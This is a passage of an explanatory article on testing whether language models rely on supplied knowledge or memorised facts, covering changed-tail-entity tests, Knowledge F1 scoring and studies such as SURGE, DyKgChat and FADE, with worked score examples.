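# Testing whether language models follow supplied facts or memorised ones: changed tail entities and Knowledge F1

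## Supplied facts, memorised facts and why ordinary scores cannot tell them apart

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. When it states a fact, the fact can come from text supplied in its input or from the text it was trained on. Many applications depend on the model using its input, but a correct answer alone rarely shows whether it did.

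Suppose a model receives the fact (Moby Dick, written by, Herman Melville) along with a question about the novel, and replies that Herman Melville wrote it. The model may have used the supplied fact, or it may have ignored the input and recalled the name, which appears in many web pages and library catalogues. A model would name Melville with a probability near 1 in either case. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the reply favours one explanation over the other. Since this ratio is also near 1, the reply gives almost no evidence of which source the model used.

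The case is a simplified version of a real one. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Kang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) describes SURGE, a system that looks up facts and passes them to a small language model, T5-small. For a user who had loved Moby Dick, the system retrieved three facts, which named Herman Melville, Norman Corwin and Ray Bradbury as writers of works with that title. The model answered that Melville wrote Moby Dick and that he also wrote The Whale. The second claim mistakes the novel's other title for a separate book. This mistake probably came from the input, where the retrieved fact gave the book's name as "Moby Dick; The Whale". The correct claim about Melville has no similar clue to show whether it came from the retrieved facts or the model's memory.

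Larger models do answer from memory when they should not. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 39 models the same questions twice, once with a passage that held the answer and once with a nearly identical passage with the key information removed, blurred or replaced. They told the models to answer only from the passage and otherwise to say that they did not know. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer when the passage lacked it, and in most model families the larger models did so more often. Some of these correct answers may be good guesses from what was left of the passage, but the increase with size is what one would expect if the models were using memory.

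### Triples, gold knowledge and two datasets

A triple is a fact written as a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Moby Dick, written by, Herman Melville). The tail entity is usually the answer that the fact supplies. A knowledge graph is a large collection of triples. It is called a graph because one can draw the entities as points and the relations as labelled arrows between them. Facts included in the model's input when it answers are called supplied knowledge, or contextual knowledge in much of the literature. Facts that the model can state from training alone are called memorised knowledge, or parametric knowledge. The word "parametric" refers to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers (also called weights) that training sets.

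In grounded generation, a model draws a response *y* from a probability distribution *p*(*y* | *x*, *k*), where *x* is the dialogue history and *k* is the supplied knowledge. A model that ignores *k* behaves as if this distribution were *p*(*y* | *x*). Whether a model uses its supplied knowledge therefore depends on how its probabilities change when *k* changes, and one response to one *k* provides very little evidence of that.

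To study grounded generation, researchers need dialogues in which they know what the human writer relied on. The fact or passage that the dataset labels as the basis for a human reply is the gold knowledge, and the reply itself is the reference response. Most of the material for the dialogue experiments comes from two datasets.

Moon, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the *OpenDialKG* dataset by pairing crowd-workers in a chat. One worker opened a conversation about a given entity, such as a film or an athlete. The other saw a list of related facts, chose those that suited the conversation and wrote a free-form reply using them. The facts came from Freebase, a public knowledge graph, which the researchers cut down to 1,190,658 triples over 100,813 entities. The dataset has 15,673 dialogues with 91,209 turns, on films, books, sport and music. Not every turn is based on a fact; Kang and colleagues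 count gold knowledge for 49% of the utterances.

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) links dialogues to sentences instead of triples. One participant, the "apprentice", played a curious learner. The other, the "wizard", saw passages that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia, picked one sentence or the option "no sentence used", and based the reply on that choice. The chosen sentence is the gold knowledge. Wizards were instructed to work it into an engaging reply rather than parrot it. The dataset contains 22,311 dialogues with 201,999 turns on 1,365 topics.

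Both datasets favour well-known subjects. Moon and colleagues drew their starting entities from sources such as lists of top films and top athletes, and dropped the less prominent entities from Freebase. Dinan and colleagues set aside 58 topics that appear only in a test set. This guards against a model learning its replies from the training dialogues, but a later model's general training may still have included the same Wikipedia articles. A large modern model has therefore probably memorised a good part of the gold knowledge in both datasets, which makes it hard to show that the model is using the supplied facts.

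### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

A text is faithful if it agrees with the supplied knowledge, whether or not that knowledge is true. *FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) defines an utterance *u* as faithful to a body of knowledge *K* if some non-empty part Γ of *K* entails it, written Γ ⊨ *u*. Entailment means that *u* must be true if everything in Γ is true, but the definition does not require Γ to be true.

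Factuality is the agreement of a text with the world. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, recommend keeping the two apart, because some earlier work had taken the source text itself as the standard of fact, and the two notions then collapse into one. Kept apart, they allow four combinations:

| Supplied triple | Response | Faithful? | Factual? |
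|---|---|---|---|
| (Moby Dick, written by, Herman Melville) | Herman Melville wrote it. | Yes | Yes |
| (Moby Dick, written by, Jane Austen) | Jane Austen wrote it. | Yes | No |
| (Moby Dick, written by, Jane Austen) | Herman Melville wrote it. | No | Yes |
| (Moby Dick, written by, Herman Melville) | Jane Austen wrote it. | No | No |

When the supplied triple is true, a model that follows it and a model that relies on memorised facts give the same answer. If it is false, the first model answers Austen and the second Melville.

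A response can also be unfaithful without contradicting anything. The human reference in the Moby Dick dialogue correctly gives the year 1851, but none of the three triples that SURGE retrieved contains a date, so they only partly support the reply.

The word "hallucination" does not mark this distinction consistently, because researchers use it in two senses. Some use it for content that the supplied knowledge does not support. Ji and colleagues adopt this sense and divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when the source says that regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may well be true. Other researchers use the word for false content. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in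 Large Language Models* (2025) starts from this sense, defining hallucination generally as plausible but nonfactual content. The same sentence can be a hallucination in one sense and not in the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that contradicts its source by stating that Sherlock Holmes has no real-world address. A researcher in summarisation might call this a hallucination, while a researcher in question answering might not, because the statement is true.

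The definition of "hallucination" can change results greatly. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people check 900 model answers for false content and then asked other models to label the same answers. Of the 300 answers written by Mistral-7B, 147 passed the human check. GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of those 147 when told to count anything absent from the short reference answer as a hallucination, and 40 of them when told to count only contradictions and false specifics.

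Kang and colleagues mix the two senses when they describe hallucination as a model disregarding the retrieved facts and responding from "memorized yet incorrect knowledge". This description leaves out a model that disregards the retrieved facts just as much but responds from *correct* memorised knowledge.

### How a model comes to remember facts, and when that is a problem

Training adjusts a model's weights so that the text it processes becomes slightly more probable, and facts enter the weights as a by-product. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to the training text of an open model called OLMo. Each encounter immediately raised the probability of the invented fact, but the gain faded as training moved on to other text. A fact lasts if the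 encounters come often enough to outpace the forgetting, which would explain why models recall famous facts well and obscure ones badly. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) summarise a common account in which certain layers of the network work like a lookup table, with the name of a person or thing as the key. However, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) reports that in two models with about eight billion parameters each, recalling a fact such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue usually took several layers, often not adjacent ones, and most facts had at least one alternative route. Because there is no single entry for a fact that an engineer could look up or delete, it is hard to tell by inspecting a model whether an answer came from memory.

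For Moby Dick this hardly matters, because the input and the memory agree. It matters a great deal when the supplied fact is newer than the training data. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of football's World Cup. Argentina were the world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match remembers the wrong champion, and a user who supplies the result wants the model to use it. Corrections make the same problem worse, because the mistaken version of a fact may have appeared many times in the training text and the correction only once, in the input. The model has no memory of private information, such as a company's own records, so it can only guess or decline to answer if it fails to read them in the input.

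Retraining a model on each new fact is a poor substitute for supplying the fact in its input. In experiments with small models and artificial biographies, Zucchet and colleagues found that training on new individuals quickly corrupted what the model had stored about the old ones. However, Fouilhé and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant false statements in a model's input, and in that case we would want the model to answer from memory.

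### What overlap with a human reference measures

The usual automatic scores for generated text compare the words of a response with those of a human reference. BLEU measures how many of the response's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the response, and its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that the two share in the same order. Unigram F1 is based on the number of single words they share. If the response has *a* words, the reference has *b*, and they share *m*, the score is 2*m*/(*a* + *b*).

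These scores give a name no more weight than any other word. The reference in the Moby Dick dialogue begins "It was written by Herman Melville in 1851", which is eight words. The correct response "Herman Melville is the author" shares two of those words and scores 4/13, or about 0.31. The false response "It was written by Jane Austen in 1851" shares six and scores 12/16, or 0.75.

Measured results show the same weakness. Kang and colleagues compared a version of T5-small that saw only the dialogue with one that also received the gold knowledge. ROUGE-L rose from 19.0 to 24.0 and unigram F1 from 22.2 to 28.8. In their own test, a separate question-answering model reads the dialogue and the response and tries to extract the right entity. It succeeded for 12.3% of responses without the gold knowledge and 63.3% with it. Supplying the fact had greatly changed the content of the responses, but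 the overlap scores rose only slightly. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, where the references were short answers to factual questions, labels based on ROUGE-L agreed only modestly with the human verdicts (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.35 to 0.47, against 0.81 between two human annotators). About three quarters of the labelling errors were false answers marked as correct.

The human reference is also an unreliable guide to the gold knowledge. Dziri and colleagues audited Wizard of Wikipedia and found that only 20.9% of the wizards' replies were faithful to the chosen sentence, while 71.4% contained hallucinations, meaning unsupported content. In one dialogue, the sentence defines surfing as a water sport, and the wizard replies about loving to surf. A model scores higher for resembling this reply, even though the reply departs from the supplied knowledge.

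Better scoring would fix some of this. The question-answering test of Kang and colleagues, for instance, would reject Jane Austen. But it would accept Herman Melville whether the model took the name from the input or from memory. Any score that depends only on the response and a true reference has this limitation, because it gives identical responses identical scores. Comparing runs with and without the supplied fact helps as long as the model knows little, as T5-small does. If a model already names Melville without the supplied fact, the comparison shows no difference. The remaining option is to make the input contradict the model's memory, which Kang and colleagues did by changing the tail entity of each gold triple before the model wrote its reply.

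## The test: replace the tail entity and compare the response with the changed fact

If a researcher changes the supplied fact to (Moby Dick, written by, Jane Austen), a model that relies on its input will probably name Austen. A model that relies on memory will almost never name her, because its training text gives it no reason to connect her with the novel. Suppose the first model names her with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.001. The ratio is then 900, whereas with the true fact it was close to 1, so a single reply is strong evidence of whether the name came from the input or from memory. Melville, the true entity the researcher removed, is called the original tail, and Austen is called the substitute tail.

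### The procedure

Kang and colleagues left out SURGE's retriever, which looks up facts, and started from the gold triples. In their words, they "randomly modify the tail entity of each gold knowledge". They then gave T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, the dialogue and the changed triple, and measured how much the words of its reply overlapped with those of the changed triple.

The measure is Knowledge F1 (KF1), from *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021). It is unigram F1 calculated against the knowledge instead of a human reference. As text, the changed triple is "Moby Dick written by Jane Austen", which has six words. The reply "Jane Austen wrote Moby Dick" has five words and shares four of them with the triple, so it scores 8/11, or about 0.73. "Herman Melville wrote Moby Dick" shares only the title and scores 4/11, or about 0.36.

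Using gold triples removes retrieval errors from the result. A retriever can miss the relevant fact or return several competing ones, as SURGE did when it found three different writers for works called Moby Dick. Either error could lower the score of a model that follows its input perfectly. A human writer also chose to mention the gold triple when replying to the same dialogue, so it is reasonable to expect a model to mention it too.

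This choice also limits the test to turns that have a gold triple, about half of the utterances in OpenDialKG. The test doesn't show how the model behaves when the useful fact comes with several irrelevant ones, as it would in ordinary use.

### The three versions of SURGE and the contrastive loss

The experiment compared three ways of training the same system. In the unsupervised version, the retriever had no labels and learned only from whether the triples it selected made the human reply more probable. The semi-supervised version also used the gold labels wherever the dataset had them. The contrastive version added a training objective that links the model's internal representation of a reply to its representation of the facts behind that reply.

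A language model represents text internally as vectors, which are lists of numbers. For training example *i*, let *z*ᵢ be the average vector of the supplied facts and *h*ᵢ the average vector of the reply. Two learned linear maps, ζ and ξ, bring the vectors into a common space, where one can compare them by the cosine of the angle between them:

*s*ᵢⱼ = cos(ζ(*z*ᵢ), ξ(*h*ⱼ))

Here *s*ᵢᵢ is the similarity between a reply and its own facts, and *s*ᵢⱼ compares the facts of example *i* with the reply from another example *j*. Training processes examples in small groups called batches, and the other members of the batch serve as the wrong answers, or negatives. Written as a quantity to minimise, the loss for example *i* is

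*L*ᵢ = −½ log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) ] − ½ log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼᵢ/τ) ]

The first term is small if the facts are more similar to their own reply than to the other replies in the batch. The second term is small if the reply is more similar to its own facts than to the other facts. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. In a batch of two examples with τ = 0.5, the loss is about 0.31 if matching pairs have a similarity of 0.8 and mismatched pairs 0.3. If all the similarities are equal, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore makes replies more similar to their own facts and less similar to the other facts in the batch.

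However, the loss depends on which negatives are in the batch. Most will concern other films, books or athletes, and a model can tell these from facts about Moby Dick by their subject alone, without using the author. The loss would directly train the model to use the tail entity only if one batch held both (Moby Dick, written by, Herman Melville) and the same triple with a different author, which will rarely happen in a dataset of true facts. An experiment is therefore needed to show whether contrastive training makes a model take the tail from its input.

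The results, on a scale from 0 to 100, were as follows. F1 is the ordinary overlap with the human reply.

| Version of SURGE | F1 | KF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 27.78 | 24.09 |
| Semi-supervised | 28.30 | 26.38 |
| Contrastive | 28.17 | 27.58 |

Ordinary F1 barely differs between the versions, but KF1 rises by about three and a half points from the unsupervised version to the contrastive one. Kang and colleagues conclude that contrastive training makes the replies more consistent with the supplied facts. Since all three versions received the same kind of gold triple, the difference must come from how T5-small used it, not from what the retriever found. Semi-supervised training probably raised KF1 indirectly, because a better retriever gave the model more relevant facts during training and the model learned to use them.

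### What the experiment leaves out

The table has no row for the same models with unchanged triples, so the level of KF1 is hard to interpret. A chatty reply can score low even if it names the substitute, because many of its words are not in any triple. A reply that names the original still scores something for repeating the head entity. An average of 27.58 could come from a model that usually states the substitute in long sentences, or from one that often repeats the head entity and then names somebody else. A run with unchanged triples would help to separate these cases. If KF1 were about as high with true tails as with changed ones, the model would seem to use a substitute as readily as the truth, but if it were much higher with true tails, memory was probably contributing.

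Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, used such controls to test models that answer multiple-choice questions with the help of ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts such as (Child, AtLocation, Classroom). They trained each model on the original graph, froze the model, and then changed every triple in the graph. In one variant, called edge rewiring, they replaced each tail with an entity that had no direct link to the head. They compared the results with those from the original graph and from a model with no graph, averaging over three runs. The correct answers stayed the same, so a model that depended on the graph's facts should have lost accuracy.

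On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, a model called RN scored 66.80% with the original graph, 66.60% with the rewired graph and 62.00% without a graph. The original graph raised the score by almost five points, and the model kept nearly all of this gain when the facts were wrong. It also scored 66.80% after Raman and colleagues deleted all but ten of the triples. Something other than the content of the facts must therefore have produced most of the gain. On a second set of questions, CommonsenseQA, the same model fell from 56.87% to 53.42% when the graph was rewired, almost exactly its score without a graph (53.41%), as one would expect if the facts mattered. The same intervention thus led to opposite conclusions about the same type of model on the two datasets, which would not have been visible without the controls.

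A more recent comparison on OpenDialKG does include an unchanged run, though it changes the entities differently. In *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025) gave models of 7 to 32 billion parameters the gold triples for each turn. One run kept the real names, and the other replaced every name in both the dialogue and the triple with a label such as "Person1". A model has memorised nothing about "Person1", so it has to rely on the input. To score each reply, they used a large model to extract the words that filled the triple's tail position, then computed the word overlap between those words and the true tail. With labels, the score rose from 83.87 to 88.91 for Qwen-14B and from 85.21 to 91.20 for QwQ, the strongest model in the study. For the smallest DeepSeek model, it rose only from 76.04 to 76.37.

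Sheikhi and colleagues attribute the gain to the models' internal knowledge, which leads replies to depart from the supplied triple when the names are real. This is plausible, and it would mean that larger models depart from their input even when it is correct and relevant. But part of the gain may come from the scoring, because an accurate reply can lose points for calling Robert Downey Jr. "RDJ", and a placeholder such as "Person1" has no nickname that could cause the same mismatch.

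The SURGE experiment also doesn't count the replies that name the original tail. KF1 averages word overlap, so a low score could mean that the model recalled Melville and let memory override the input, or only that it said it loved the book and didn't mention the author. Kang and colleagues could have adapted their question-answering test to count these replies, but Sheikhi and colleagues found a serious fault in that test. They built 20,000 sentences on the pattern "George R.R. Martin is not found in the database" and paired them with questions that the sentences don't answer, such as who wrote *Game of Thrones*. The question-answering model extracted the name every time. The replacement that Sheikhi and colleagues developed, which uses a large language model, recognised 79% of the questions as unanswerable.

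The fault matters especially for changed facts. A reply such as "I don't think Jane Austen wrote Moby Dick" contains the substitute but rejects it. Any method that only checks for the name would count this as a success, and the reply would also get a good KF1 score. A proper count would therefore need to sort replies by whether they assert the substitute, the original, or neither.

Kang and colleagues report that all their results come from a single run. Both the training of the models and the choice of substitutes involve randomness, and one run gives no estimate of how much the scores would vary. The 1.20-point KF1 gap between the semi-supervised and contrastive versions could plausibly shrink or vanish in a second run. The 3.49-point gap between the unsupervised and contrastive versions is less likely to do so, but estimating its margin of error would require more runs.

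### An earlier version with television characters

Four years before SURGE, *DyKgChat* (Tuan, Chen and Lee, 2019) used changed triples to test whether dialogue models adapt to new facts. Tuan and colleagues built a knowledge graph of the characters in each of two television series, the Chinese palace drama *Hou Gong Zhen Huan Zhuan* and the American sitcom *Friends*, and used the scripts as dialogue. Television plots are useful here because characters' friends, lovers and homes change from one episode to the next. A model should reply correctly from the current graph without retraining. An update replaces a triple (*h*, *r*, *t*) with either (*h*, *r*, *t*′), which changes the tail, or (*h*, *r*′, *t*), which changes the relation.

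Each exchange came with a small graph of the paths connecting the entities in the message to those in the human reply. Tuan and colleagues changed these graphs at random in three ways. The "All" condition shuffled the graphs within a batch, so a message was generally paired with facts meant for another exchange. "Last1", the condition closest to the SURGE test, replaced only the entity that the model had predicted. "Last2" replaced the last two steps of the path leading to that entity.

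The change rate is the share of replies that differ from what the model wrote with the original graph. The accurate change rate counts only the changed replies in which an entity from the right set replaced the one originally predicted. For Last1 and Last2, the right set contains the random substitutes, so the rate is close to the share of replies that follow the changed fact. For All, it contains every entity in the new graph, so the condition is much easier to meet. A standard model called MemNet, which stores the triples in a memory and weighs them all when it writes, had an accurate change rate of 62.19% on the palace drama under All and only 1.17% under Last1.

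The results for Last1, in per cent, show how far the two rates can diverge:

| Model | Drama: change rate | Drama: accurate change rate | *Friends*: change rate | *Friends*: accurate change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemNet | 31.78 | 1.17 | 19.22 | 0.91 |
| TAware | 68.33 | 1.95 | 26.52 | 0.35 |
| KAware | 90.89 | 13.06 | 50.92 | 2.77 |
| Qadpt | 77.33 | 66.67 | 38.62 | 30.85 |

TAware and KAware are adapted from earlier dialogue models, while Tuan and colleagues designed Qadpt for this task. On the palace drama, KAware changed nine replies in ten when a single entity changed, but it rarely produced the new entity. Judged only by whether replies changed, KAware would have appeared the most responsive of the four models. A changed reply shows that the input affected the model, but the effect may be little more than noise.

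Qadpt does better because of how it chooses entities. At each position in the reply, one part of the model decides whether the next item should be an ordinary word or an entity from the graph. If it should be an entity, the model finds one by walking along the graph's edges. Let **s** be a vector that marks the entities mentioned in the message, and let **A** record which triples exist, with 1 for a triple in the graph and 0 for any other. The model computes a matrix **R**ₜ of probabilities for following each type of relation, and multiplies it by **A** to get a matrix **T**ₜ of probabilities for stepping from one entity to another. The probabilities of the entities after *N* steps are

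**k**ₜ = **s**ᵀ(**T**ₜ)ᴺ

with *N* = 6 in the experiments. If a researcher deletes the edge from Phoebe to David and adds one from Phoebe to Mike, the walk can no longer reach David along the old edge. In an example from *Friends*, the reply duly changed from "David is, David, is it?" to "Mike?", which follows the graph but is hardly good conversation.

Qadpt's success therefore reflects its construction more than the abilities of neural models in general. T5-small has no such mechanism. It receives the triple as part of its input, but its design still allows it to name an entity that the triple does not contain. Even Qadpt often failed to produce the substitute. Its accurate change rate fell to 16.82% on the drama when two steps of the path changed. On *Friends*, most of its replies did not change at all, perhaps because only about 16% of turns in that series mention an entity from the graph,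 which would teach a model to reply without one.

The networks in *DyKgChat* were also small and had no general training on web text, so what they remembered about the characters came mainly from the scripts. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether a model responds to its input, but a weak guide to how a model behaves when it has read the original fact many times.

### Changing the response instead of the fact

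Some datasets contain swapped entities for a different purpose and are easy to confuse with this test. In *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) built a dataset called FADE from OpenDialKG. They left the knowledge unchanged and swapped entities in the human replies, creating artificial hallucinations, meaning content the knowledge does not support. They then trained programs on these replies to detect such errors.

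The swaps vary in how obvious they are. If the original reply names the director Christopher Nolan, a "soft" swap might use Steven Spielberg, who is similar but has no link to the film. A "hard" swap might use Joe Biden, who is also a person but otherwise unrelated. An "intrinsic" swap takes the wrong entity from the facts around the original one, such as the film *The Dark Knight Rises* in place of Nolan. Das and colleagues chose the replacements with a search system that ranks entities by how closely their facts match those of the original.

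Similar replacements from outside the supplied facts were the hardest to detect. The best detector for them reached an F1 of 74.80 in telling altered replies from unaltered ones, compared with 87 to 91 for the other kinds. This F1 combines the share of altered replies that the detector flags with the share of flagged replies that are altered, and does not measure word overlap. Crowd-workers also checked replies from a GPT-2 model that Das and colleagues had trained on OpenDialKG. They found hallucinations in 21% to 37% of the replies, depending on the method used to select words. Similar replacements, also called soft errors, were the most common type.

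FADE tests the detector, whereas the SURGE experiment tests the model that writes the reply. A FADE example pairs a true fact with a reply that somebody has deliberately made wrong, so it doesn't show what a model would do with a false fact. A FADE detector could be used to score replies in the changed-fact test, since it takes both the knowledge and the reply as input, but its scores might be wrong. In FADE's altered replies, the swapped entity generally makes the statement false as well as unsupported, so a detector could learn to recognise some of them from memorised facts, without comparing them with the supplied knowledge. Given the triple that credits Moby Dick to Jane Austen, such a detector would accept "Herman Melville" and reject "Jane Austen", even though "Jane Austen" is the answer that matches the triple.

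### The argument from a high score

To get from a high KF1 on changed facts to a conclusion about the model, one needs four premises:

1. The model remembers the original fact, and the changed fact is new to it.
2. KF1 rises when the response states the substitute tail and falls when it states the original tail.
3. If the response states the substitute tail, the model has used the supplied fact.
4. The way a model behaves with false facts shows how it behaves with true ones.

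The conclusion is that the model follows what it is given. Each premise can fail independently of the others.

The test depends on the first premise to create a conflict between input and memory. If the model has no memory of who wrote Moby Dick, then naming Austen shows that it can use its input, but not that it prefers its input to its memory. This could well be the case for T5-small, which seldom produced the right entity when it saw the dialogue alone. The comparison between the three versions of SURGE would still be valid, because models without relevant memories can differ in how reliably they use a supplied fact, but the test would not support the broader claim that the replies come from the input *instead of* memory. The changed fact may also be one that the model already knows, because many relations have several true tails and a random draw can replace one actor in a film with another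 member of the cast. Raman and colleagues guarded against this by excluding every entity that already had a link to the head, which works only as far as the graph is complete.

The second premise is only about the score. "Herman Melville wrote Moby Dick" supports it, because that reply scores half as much as the one naming Austen. But the two replies are equally long and differ only in the name. Across real replies, average KF1 also depends on how long each reply is and how often it repeats the head entity or the relation. A model could gain a few points by mentioning the title more often while still naming Melville.

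The third premise concerns what caused the model's reply. A model may copy a conspicuous name from its input without connecting it to the question. The reply "Jane Austen is one of my favourites" repeats the substitute without saying that she wrote the book. Even "Jane Austen wrote Moby Dick" might result from the model inserting whatever name the input contains. If so, it would produce the same sentence from a triple saying that Austen *disliked* the novel.

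The fourth premise is that the result also holds in ordinary use, where people mostly supply facts they believe to be true. A model that recognises a fact as false may treat it differently from a true one. It might refuse to repeat that Austen wrote Moby Dick but rely closely on a correct triple about an obscure novel. Its low score in the test would then understate how well it uses correct information. The test can also overstate this, if the changed fact is so strange that the model attends to an input it would otherwise have ignored.

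## Knowledge F1: what the score counts and what it misses

The tail is only a small part of what KF1 counts. In "Moby Dick written by Jane Austen", two of the six words name the author, and the other four count just as much. A high KF1 therefore doesn't by itself show that a reply states the supplied tail.

### How the score works

KF1 treats the response and the knowledge as two unordered collections of words. Programs that calculate it usually convert both texts to lower case and strip the punctuation first, and many also drop the articles "a", "an" and "the". With *a* words in the response, *b* in the knowledge and *m* in common, the unigram F1 formula 2*m*/(*a* + *b*) is the harmonic mean of two proportions:

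precision = *m*/*a*  recall = *m*/*b*

Precision is the share of the response's words that appear in the knowledge, and recall is the share of the knowledge's words that appear in the response. Each occurrence of a word can match only one occurrence in the other text. Knowledge F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. If the knowledge is "Moby Dick written by Jane Austen", the one-word reply "Austen" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/6, so it scores 0.29. Word order doesn't affect the score, so "Jane Austen written by Moby Dick" gets a perfect 1.

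### Why a model can score higher than a person

Shuster, Poff and colleagues introduced KF1 in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* because they wanted to know whether their dialogue models used the Wikipedia passages they retrieved or merely copied common words from them. Their main experiments used BART-Large (400 million parameters) on Wizard of Wikipedia and on CMU_DoG, a set of conversations about films. The table shows how much the model's reply overlaps with the human reply (F1) and with the gold knowledge (KF1), on a scale from 0 to 100.

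| Replies | Wizard: F1 | Wizard: KF1 | CMU_DoG: F1 | CMU_DoG: KF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART without knowledge | 21.0 | 17.7 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| BART with retrieved passages | 22.5 | 26.0 | 14.8 | 8.2 |
| BART with gold knowledge | 39.1 | 61.2 | 15.5 | 8.6 |
| Human replies | 100 | 35.9 | 100 | 5.21 |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, retrieval raised F1 by 1.5 points but KF1 by 8.3. This is good evidence that the retrieved passages changed what the replies were about, a change that ordinary F1 barely reflects.

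With the gold knowledge, BART scored 61.2 on KF1, far above the 35.9 of the people whose replies it was trained to imitate. A reply that copied the gold sentence word for word would score 100. The human wizards paraphrased the sentence and added remarks of their own, both of which lower KF1. A model that scores higher than they did is therefore probably just copying more, rather than using the knowledge better.

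On CMU_DoG, even the model without any knowledge scored higher than the humans. Scores are this low largely because the knowledge is long, with each reply compared against a whole section of a Wikipedia article. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) gives an average knowledge length of 215 words for this dataset and 27 for Wizard of Wikipedia. A 15-word reply copied entirely from a 215-word section has perfect precision but very low recall, and scores 30/230, or 0.13. The same reply copied from a 27-word passage scores 30/42, or 0.71. KF1 values are therefore not comparable between datasets with different kinds of knowledge, such as six-word triples and passages.

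Shuster and colleagues also checked KF1 against human judgement. Researchers from their laboratory rated 100 replies from each of nine systems and found factually incorrect content in 68.2% of the replies from BART without retrieval, but in 7.9% to 21.5% of those from the eight systems with retrieval. Across the nine systems, KF1 correlated at −0.95 with the rate of incorrect content and at 0.94 with the share of replies that contained correct knowledge. For ordinary F1, the figures were −0.55 and 0.61. KF1 also correlated at −0.66 with how engaging the raters found the replies, as one would expect if high scores come partly from copying.

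These correlations are strong, but they come from only nine systems, and the one without retrieval is so far from the rest that it may account for much of the pattern. The correlations also depend on the supplied knowledge being true. The raters counted any factually wrong reply as a hallucination, so they would have counted "Moby Dick was written by Jane Austen" as one. When the supplied fact has been changed, the reply with the highest KF1 is false, so the correlation with accuracy should reverse.

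The same paper proposed a second score, Rare F1, to stop common words from inflating the result. It compares a response with the human reply but ignores the most frequent words, which together make up half of all the words in the dataset's human messages. Its correlations with the human ratings were nearly as strong as those of KF1 (−0.84 and 0.87). It would be a poor choice for testing changed facts, though, because the human reply still names Herman Melville, so a model that ignored the changed triple would score higher.

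### Three replies to one changed fact

Suppose the supplied triple is "Moby Dick written by Jane Austen", and consider three possible replies:

| Reply | Words | Shared | Precision | Recall | KF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moby Dick was written by Herman Melville | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Moby Dick was written by Jane Austen | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| I think it is by Jane Austen, and I really loved reading it at school | 15 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

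The reply that names Melville ignores the changed fact but scores 0.62 because it repeats the title and the words "written by". The chatty reply follows the changed fact but scores less than half as much, because it refers to the book as "it" and adds ten words that are not in the triple. KF1 would therefore wrongly rank a model that always replied in the Melville style above one that always replied in the chatty style. A model that answered "I'm not sure who wrote that one" would score 0, well below a model that contradicted its input.

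The comparison between the two seven-word replies comes out correctly because they differ only in the name. In general, if two replies have the same length *a* and differ only in whether they name the substitute or an equally long original, their scores differ by

2*t*/(*a* + *b*)

where *t* is the number of words in the tail. For the seven-word replies this is 4/13, or 0.31. For replies of 25 words it falls to 4/31, or 0.13. The longer the replies, the less the author's name matters to the score and the more easily other differences can hide it.

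This makes the 3.49-point gap in KF1 between the contrastive and unsupervised versions of SURGE harder to interpret. Suppose the replies averaged 15 words, the triples six and the tails two. Switching from another two-word name to the substitute would add about 19 points to a reply's score, so the gap would mean that about 18 more replies in every hundred named the substitute. But the gap would be the same if every reply named the same author as before and the average reply shrank from 15 words to about 12 while keeping the words it shared with the triple. Shorter replies would probably have raised ordinary F1 too, and it rose by only 0.39 points, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Reporting the average reply length would have helped to settle this.

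Both runs also have to pick words from the model's probabilities in the same way. One of the retrieval systems from Shuster and colleagues had a KF1 of 26.5 with beam search, which looks for a reply with a high overall probability, and 19.3 when the program drew words at random from the more likely ones. That difference, with the same model, is twice as large as the one in the SURGE experiment.

A simple correction is to score each reply against both the changed triple and the original one and subtract the second score from the first. Words from the head and the relation then cancel out. The reply that names Melville gets 0.62 − 0.92, or about −0.31. The short reply that names Austen gets +0.31, and the chatty one gets 0.29 − 0.10, or +0.19. The refusal gets 0. All four values have the right sign, although length still affects their size. A reply such as "Jane Austen didn't write it" would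 still count as following the fact.

### How much of the score comes without the answer

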